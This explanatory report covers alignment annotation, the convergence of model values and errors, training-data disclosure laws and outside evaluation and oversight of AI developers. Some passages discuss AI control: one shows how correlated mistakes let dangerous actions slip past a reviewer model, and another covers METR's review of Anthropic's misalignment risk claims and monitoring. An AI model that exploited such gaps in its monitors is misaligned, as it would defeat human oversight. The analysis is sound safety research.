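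PRISM was an attempt to include many more kinds of people. Its participants were born in 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, often about their values or a controversial subject. They broadly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated value alignment at only 54 on average and disagreed widely about it. Kirk and colleagues note that the participants still leaned White, Western and educated, and that all of them spoke English.

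A broader group of annotators can't express a preference for an answer they don't see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says he is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model offers two secular replies, an annotator's choice between them doesn't show whether they would have preferred one that draws on their faith.

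Researchers, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to reflect different values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or economic security versus self-expression. Their choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular reasoning and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of participants' preferences. Another model classified the 21 models' answers. It was 80 to 91% accurate on answers whose values the researchers already knew.

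PRISM has the same weakness, because its participants chose among answers that were too similar. Standard training methods could not learn traditional or security-minded preferences well from it. Researchers found a cheap remedy, which was to ask a single model for four answers that represent diverse values. This raised the share of answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and answers from one model prompted this way worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models. Meta has released 233,319 comparisons collected with this method, so a small developer can use them for free.

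### Whether shared data produces shared values

Two developers can buy the same ratings but train different models, because each decides how to use them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to requests related to gender. People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time, and men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did.

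The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings gave results on toxicity that were 3.4 percentage points better than training on men's. How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect. Keeping every rater's judgment reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's view. Two customers of the same vendor could easily choose different ways to combine ratings.

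A reward model's values also depend on the model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model to versions of "Love". Across 54 such questions, the Llama group gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma group to words about relationships.

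To isolate the cause, the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a similar gap between Alibaba's Qwen and the other two remained even with that much data. The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, and the controlled training used small models, but it counts against the idea that shared annotation data is enough to give models the same values.

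Models' values may also become uniform because small developers often start from one of a few open-weight models and may inherit its values whatever data they buy. Overriding those values with 100,000 human comparisons would cost $130,000 at $1.30 each. AI feedback would cost much less, but the developer would then import the values of the model providing it.

### How similar models are

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), is the best-known evidence that models are converging. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per request from each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and sometimes used the same phrases when writing an advertisement for phone cases.

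The comparison shows the similarity extends across companies and model sizes. It can't separate the possible causes, which include shared web text, similar post-training, and training on one another's outputs. Jiang and colleagues say a full causal analysis was beyond the scope of their study, partly because developers keep their training details private.

The scores also exaggerate how alike the ideas are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as convergence. The original study's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so the exaggeration doesn't explain all of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors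 about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the models' answers more varied. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

When models share mistakes, it matters more for safety than when they share metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Exam writers choose wrong answers that look plausible, so two people who were both wrong would probably also agree more than a third of the time.

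Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by only about two percentage points. More accurate models agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. Splitting one company into two would therefore remove little of the overlap, which may grow as models improve.

Correlated forecasting errors are weaker evidence of similar training than they seem, because the models are scored against the same outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests shared training data, similar human feedback and similar designs as causes, without separating them. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so the shared outcome alone can produce a high correlation. If half the events happen and two forecasters make guesses around 50%, with a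 standard deviation of 20 points, that are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86.

Models differ more when a request forces them to choose between values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI using over 300,000 such requests. One request was for a claim, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely halve a company's costs. The models' answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's Gemini emphasized emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models favored efficiency.

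The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so the count doesn't show how often models differ in ordinary use. Still, consistent differences between companies' models are hard to explain if shared vendors determine a model's values. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) also found some differences between models from Chinese and other developers on moral and personality questions, but it tested too few models in each group for firm conclusions.

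### When shared judgment makes decisions worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how a shared tool can do harm even when it is more accurate than the alternatives. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluators or an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

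Suppose there are three candidates and only one is suitable. A firm's evaluators rank her first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60%. Otherwise she is equally likely to come second or third, and the order of the other two is random.

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever it ranks her in the top two, which happens 60% + 20% = 80% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the first firm hires her 50% of the time. When the first firm doesn't hire her, the second does 62.5% of the time: 50% because its separate ranking puts her first, and 12.5% because it puts her second and the first firm has already hired the person above her. One of the two firms therefore hires her 50% + 0.5 × 62.5% = 81.25% of the time.

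| Choice of ranking | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 40.6% | 81.25% |
| One uses the algorithm, one its evaluators | 47.5% with the algorithm, 37.5% without | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. At 70% accuracy, for example, there is an 85% chance that one of the firms hires her when both use it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

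Individuals can still suffer when everyone uses similar tools. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Careful recruiters might also have rejected some of those applicants as poor matches.

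Correlated failures can do much more harm when one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a company has a second model review the first one's actions, and each model misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of dangerous actions get past both models. If the reviewer misses half of the dangerous actions that the first model misses, 5% get past both. Buying the reviewer from another developer helps only if it makes different mistakes, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that the company should test whether it does before relying on it.

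### More developers and weaker safeguards

More developers could also make AI less safe, because someone who wants help with an attack needs only one capable model with poor safeguards. If each developer had an independent 5% chance of releasing such a model, the chance that at least one did would be 19% with four developers and 56% with 16. But a developer that trains its models differently might notice a blind spot that the others share. Variety therefore helps most where models check one another.

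Sharing safety data and methods can help the weakest developers catch up. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, finds that safeguards differ widely across four leading models and proposes a minimum standard built from defenses that developers already use. If every developer relied only on these defenses, all would share any remaining gaps, but a developer that does almost no safety training would still gain more from adopting them than it would lose in variety.

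There is little evidence that larger developers are more careful, although a few careful firms might do better than many careless ones. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published grades that seven experts had given nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic led in five of six areas, although the panel criticized its military work. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about a third of OpenAI's, so the developer with the most sales did not get the highest grade.

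The leaders also scored well only in comparison with other companies. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry did poorly on existential threats. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes a review that found leading companies backing away from some safety protocols, which suggests that large budgets don't guarantee lasting commitments.

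Nine companies are too few to show how safety effort varies with size, and the grades don't adjust for staff or spending. A better study would run the same private safety tests on models from dozens of developers and compare the results with each developer's size. It would also compare developers that started from the same open-weight model, to separate their own safety work from the safety training already in that model. Automated audits like the one Chen and colleagues used could make such a study affordable.

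## Evidence on outside oversight of training data

A regulator or researcher assessing how a developer taught its model what to refuse would want to know who made the judgments, what instructions they followed and how many they made. Developers have reasons to keep this private. A rival could save money by copying an expensive dataset, and copyright lawsuits make it risky to publish details. Outsiders can test the finished model instead, but good tests depend on the same scarce experts that developers hire.

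### What companies disclose by choice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of openness. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they have made public, with one point for each adequate disclosure. One question covers the pay, location and legal protection of the people who produce training data. The index measures only disclosure, so a company can earn that point while paying these workers badly.

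Two researchers separately scored each of 13 companies on every question, and they agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then saw their scores and could object or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The two scores are only roughly comparable because 55 of the questions were new and the researchers had made some of the others stricter. A clearer sign of declining openness is that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

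The first group of questions in the table covers how a company obtained its data. The second covers the data's size, languages and topics, and whether outsiders can see or recreate it.

| Company | Data acquisition (12 questions) | Data properties (5 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
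| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Three of the 12 acquisition questions concern annotation: where new human-made data comes from, what instructions its producers get, and how the company treats them. The 2025 index does not score these three separately, but OpenAI earned only one of the 12 points (8%), so it missed at least two of them. xAI missed all three. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) had already found persistent secrecy about data labor across most developers.

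IBM's perfect score shows that a company can answer these questions and stay in business, though IBM does not compete at the frontier. IBM also published a cost breakdown for its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model. Of about $10 million, it spent $4 million on processing data and $2 million each on finding good training settings, the final pretraining run and post-training. Data processing cost twice as much as the final run. If OpenAI or Anthropic published the same breakdown, outsiders could replace much of their guesswork about the company's data spending, although they still could not separate payments to annotators from other costs.

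Open-weight models don't solve the problem either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including providers of open-source models, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies this requirement to all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. The requirement therefore covers annotation and RL environments.

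The Commission requires little detail, however. To protect trade secrets, it does not ask how providers curate their data or in what proportions they mix it. Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Suppose a developer with 12 trillion tokens of web text buys a million expert answers of 1,000 tokens each. At $50 an answer, this costs $50 million but adds less than 0.01% to the total, so the developer ticks the same box as before.

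California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers data used to train, test, validate or fine-tune a model, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of the data under 12 headings, including its sources, its approximate size and any cleaning or filtering. For labeled datasets, they must describe the types of labels. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that the act may also apply to companies that materially modify someone else's model, so a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model may have to comply.

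The EU has stronger penalties than California, whose act sets none of its own. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million.

xAI has sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported. According to the legal site Mondaq, the judge accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had argued in generalities and had not explained what set its own data apart. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision by the end of the year. A better-documented claim might still succeed, and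 expert tasks that a developer commissioned for itself would make a stronger case than text copied from the web.

### What developers have published under these laws

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and has two sentences on data made by vendors and experts. OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and that it worked with experienced professionals on data representing real office work. The summary does not name any vendors or give the number of people, tasks or hours.

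Other parts are similarly vague. The Commission's template calls for a list of the web domains that supplied the most text, but OpenAI names none and describes only types of site, such as patent repositories. It is more specific about synthetic data, much of which came from three of its own earlier models. It also confirms that it may train on data from people's use of ChatGPT and Codex.

The threat of fines may have affected the timing of OpenAI's disclosure more than its extent. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, four days before the Commission could start imposing fines.

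The California statements contain even less. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions annotation only as information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate." Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions datasets the company commissioned and others distilled from models. Inflection is much smaller than OpenAI but disclosed about as much.

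Anthropic's statement is longer and lists human preference data, safety data and labeling services. Johnston considers it possibly the best of its kind but still inadequate in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* Anthropic gives the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens," although Meta had trained a model on 15 trillion by 2024. It also refers readers to its model documentation for the dates it collected public data, but Johnston could not find them in the document for its latest public model at the time.

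More detail of the same kind might not help much. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that a list of contents does not explain why a developer chose them, and that developers make a messy series of decisions look orderly when they describe it afterwards. This applies strongly to human feedback, because a reader can learn little from a million comparisons without knowing whether annotators were told to prefer caution or helpfulness.

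The public has learned about annotators' instructions by accident. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly made by Surge, that told workers which websites to use and which to avoid when helping to train Claude. Anyone could open it on Google Drive until Business Insider raised the matter. The file contained more information about how annotators worked than any of the legal disclosures.

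### Tests also need experts

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can still test the model, but building a good test takes a lot of skilled work even when the tasks are free. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of coding ability, used real software faults from GitHub. To build it in 2024, OpenAI paid 93 programmers to check 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly graded.

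In February 2026, OpenAI said the test had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the automatic graders were faulty. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed. They found serious faults in 82 of them (about 59%), or about one in six of the full 500 tasks. Commonly, the graders rejected correct solutions. The original reviewers had made about 5,100 checks without catching these faults.

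Outside evaluators could not easily have discovered the first problem, because it depends on what was in the training data. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it reports.

A private test avoids this problem but costs more. At the prices that Barber and Denain heard, 500 workplace tasks would cost $100,000 to $1 million. An evaluator also needs exclusive rights to stop the vendor from selling the same tasks to developers as training material, which could raise the price to $5 million. That is 0.5% of OpenAI's $1 billion data budget, but few universities could afford it.

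Evaluators can save money by using fewer tasks, but the results become less reliable. If a model passes half the tasks, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 500 tasks and 5 points with 100. With the smaller test, an evaluator could easily miss a real difference of five points between two models.

Private tests also become too easy as models improve. Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its mathematics test, in July 2025. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and the best score at launch was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

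### Who pays for the tests

OpenAI funded the original set of problems in FrontierMath, a test used on its own models, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known about the funding. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors.

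This does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by buying data on the same topics. OpenAI had reported a score of over 25% for o3, and Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the public version. Differences in computing power, problem set or model version could explain that gap, but Epoch AI's secrecy had made innocent explanations harder to believe. Still, OpenAI paid for a test that other researchers used for almost two years.

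Data vendors have a more lasting conflict of interest, because many of them both sell training tasks and publish tests. Mercor has a benchmark of professional work, and UniPat makes both tasks and tests. Scale helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert questions, and ranks models on its own leaderboards. It makes sense for one company to do both, since the work is similar.

A vendor that both sells training data and tests models can gain by writing a test that its own data prepares models for, even if it never leaks a question. It may also hesitate to publish a poor result for a customer that provides a large share of its revenue. Meta owns 49% of Scale, which ranks Meta's models against those of Meta's rivals.

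None of this proves that a vendor has favored anyone, but a researcher could look for signs of favoritism. Suppose models from a vendor's customers outscore other developers' models by eight points on the vendor's test but by only three on an independent test of the same skills. The five-point difference could mean that training on the vendor's data helps models answer the vendor's style of question, or that the independent test measures the skills less well. The researcher would therefore need several tests for comparison.

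Financial auditing offers a precedent for a remedy. Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the public companies they audit. A similar rule would let a vendor sell a developer either training data or an official evaluation, but not both. This would lower quality somewhat, because the vendors know the most about building tasks.

### What an evaluator with special access could conclude

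METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen more of Anthropic's internal evidence than most outsiders. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR used unpublished material from Anthropic to examine the company's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. In May, METR (2026) posted an updated review next to the original and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. An evaluator without legal power could thus get a developer to reconsider its report.

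METR's October 2026 review covered a different part of a later Anthropic report, the part on misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

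Access made METR more critical on one point. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Its agreement depended on the models' limited capabilities and could not extend to a more capable model, so an evaluator has to repeat the work with each generation.

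The comparisons and instructions used in training show what a developer tried to reward, and an expert could find gaps in them. An evaluator needs this data to judge whether the training was sensible. But a model can generalize from the same examples in more than one way, so the evaluator also needs access to the model to find out what it learned and whether the training worked.

### Whether a few firms are easier to oversee

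Concentration lets a regulator inspect each developer more often with the same staff. If a thorough inspection takes one team three months, a regulator with one team could inspect four developers every year. If there were 16, it could inspect each only once every four years, and developers would replace their models many times between inspections.

A concentrated vendor market would also make outside oversight easier, because one inspection of Mercor could cover part of the data of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That inspection would miss any data the developers produce themselves, which may be the most sensitive part.

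However, large developers have more power to resist oversight. METR depends on Anthropic's permission for much of what it sees, including the unpublished version of the company's report on sabotage risks that METR (2026) used in another review, and Anthropic could decline next time. Developers can also fight disclosure in court or through politics. Johnston writes that OpenAI affiliates are behind a $140 million political fund that targets state lawmakers who pass AI rules.

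The transparency scores don't suggest that a few big firms would be more open. Wan and colleagues found that the five companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, published less than the other eight companies about the data, computing and other resources behind their models, but slightly more about how people may use them. The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions because they take on some of the risk of using a model.

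Regulators can also compare developers when there are several. xAI has a harder time arguing that it is impossible to comply with AB 2013 when OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted their statements. If there were only one developer, regulators could not check such a claim against what others had done.

Independent experts may be the scarcest resource. Besiroglu left Epoch AI in 2025 to found Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, with two Epoch colleagues. People who can write a hard, fair test can usually earn more by writing training tasks. If four developers employ or contract with most of these people, an evaluator has to recruit from those who depend on the companies they would be judging. The evaluator is also in a weaker position with four developers than with 16, because it could lose a quarter of its access by offending one.

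On balance, a regulator with legal powers and its own experts benefits from having fewer firms to inspect. But most current oversight of training data relies on voluntary cooperation, and an overseer in that position is probably better off with more developers.

### Disclosure, audits and shared tests

Disclosure is the cheapest response, and it would be more useful if developers also reported how many people produced feedback, in which countries, through which vendors, and within what range of total cost. This information would reveal little that a rival could copy. The public would learn more about a model's values from the instructions given to annotators, but publishing them would also save competitors some work. That would help newcomers, though a developer might invest less in good instructions if it had to give them away.

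Even short forms can be a greater burden for small companies. The Commission allows for this by asking small and medium-sized companies for fewer domain names, and by limiting the summary for a modified model to the data used in the modification.

Audited access can reach what developers won't publish. An auditor bound to secrecy could draw a random sample of the feedback data and check it against the developer's description. If 1% of the records have some fault, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them with a probability of

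1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

The number of records an auditor needs to check hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so the audit can cost far less than the data did. Checking 300 ordinary comparisons would cost $2,500 at ten minutes each and $50 an hour. Checking 300 expert tasks would cost $225,000 at five hours each and $150 an hour. The calculation assumes that the developer hands over the complete dataset, so an auditor would want to compare it with vendors' invoices and training run records.

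Unlike private audits, public test sets let anyone check a result, but they become less reliable over time, as SWE-bench Verified shows. A public fund that buys tasks could combine the benefits of both by keeping each year's new tasks secret until it has tested every developer's models, then publishing the tasks. Researchers could then examine them for faults, and small developers could train on them for free.
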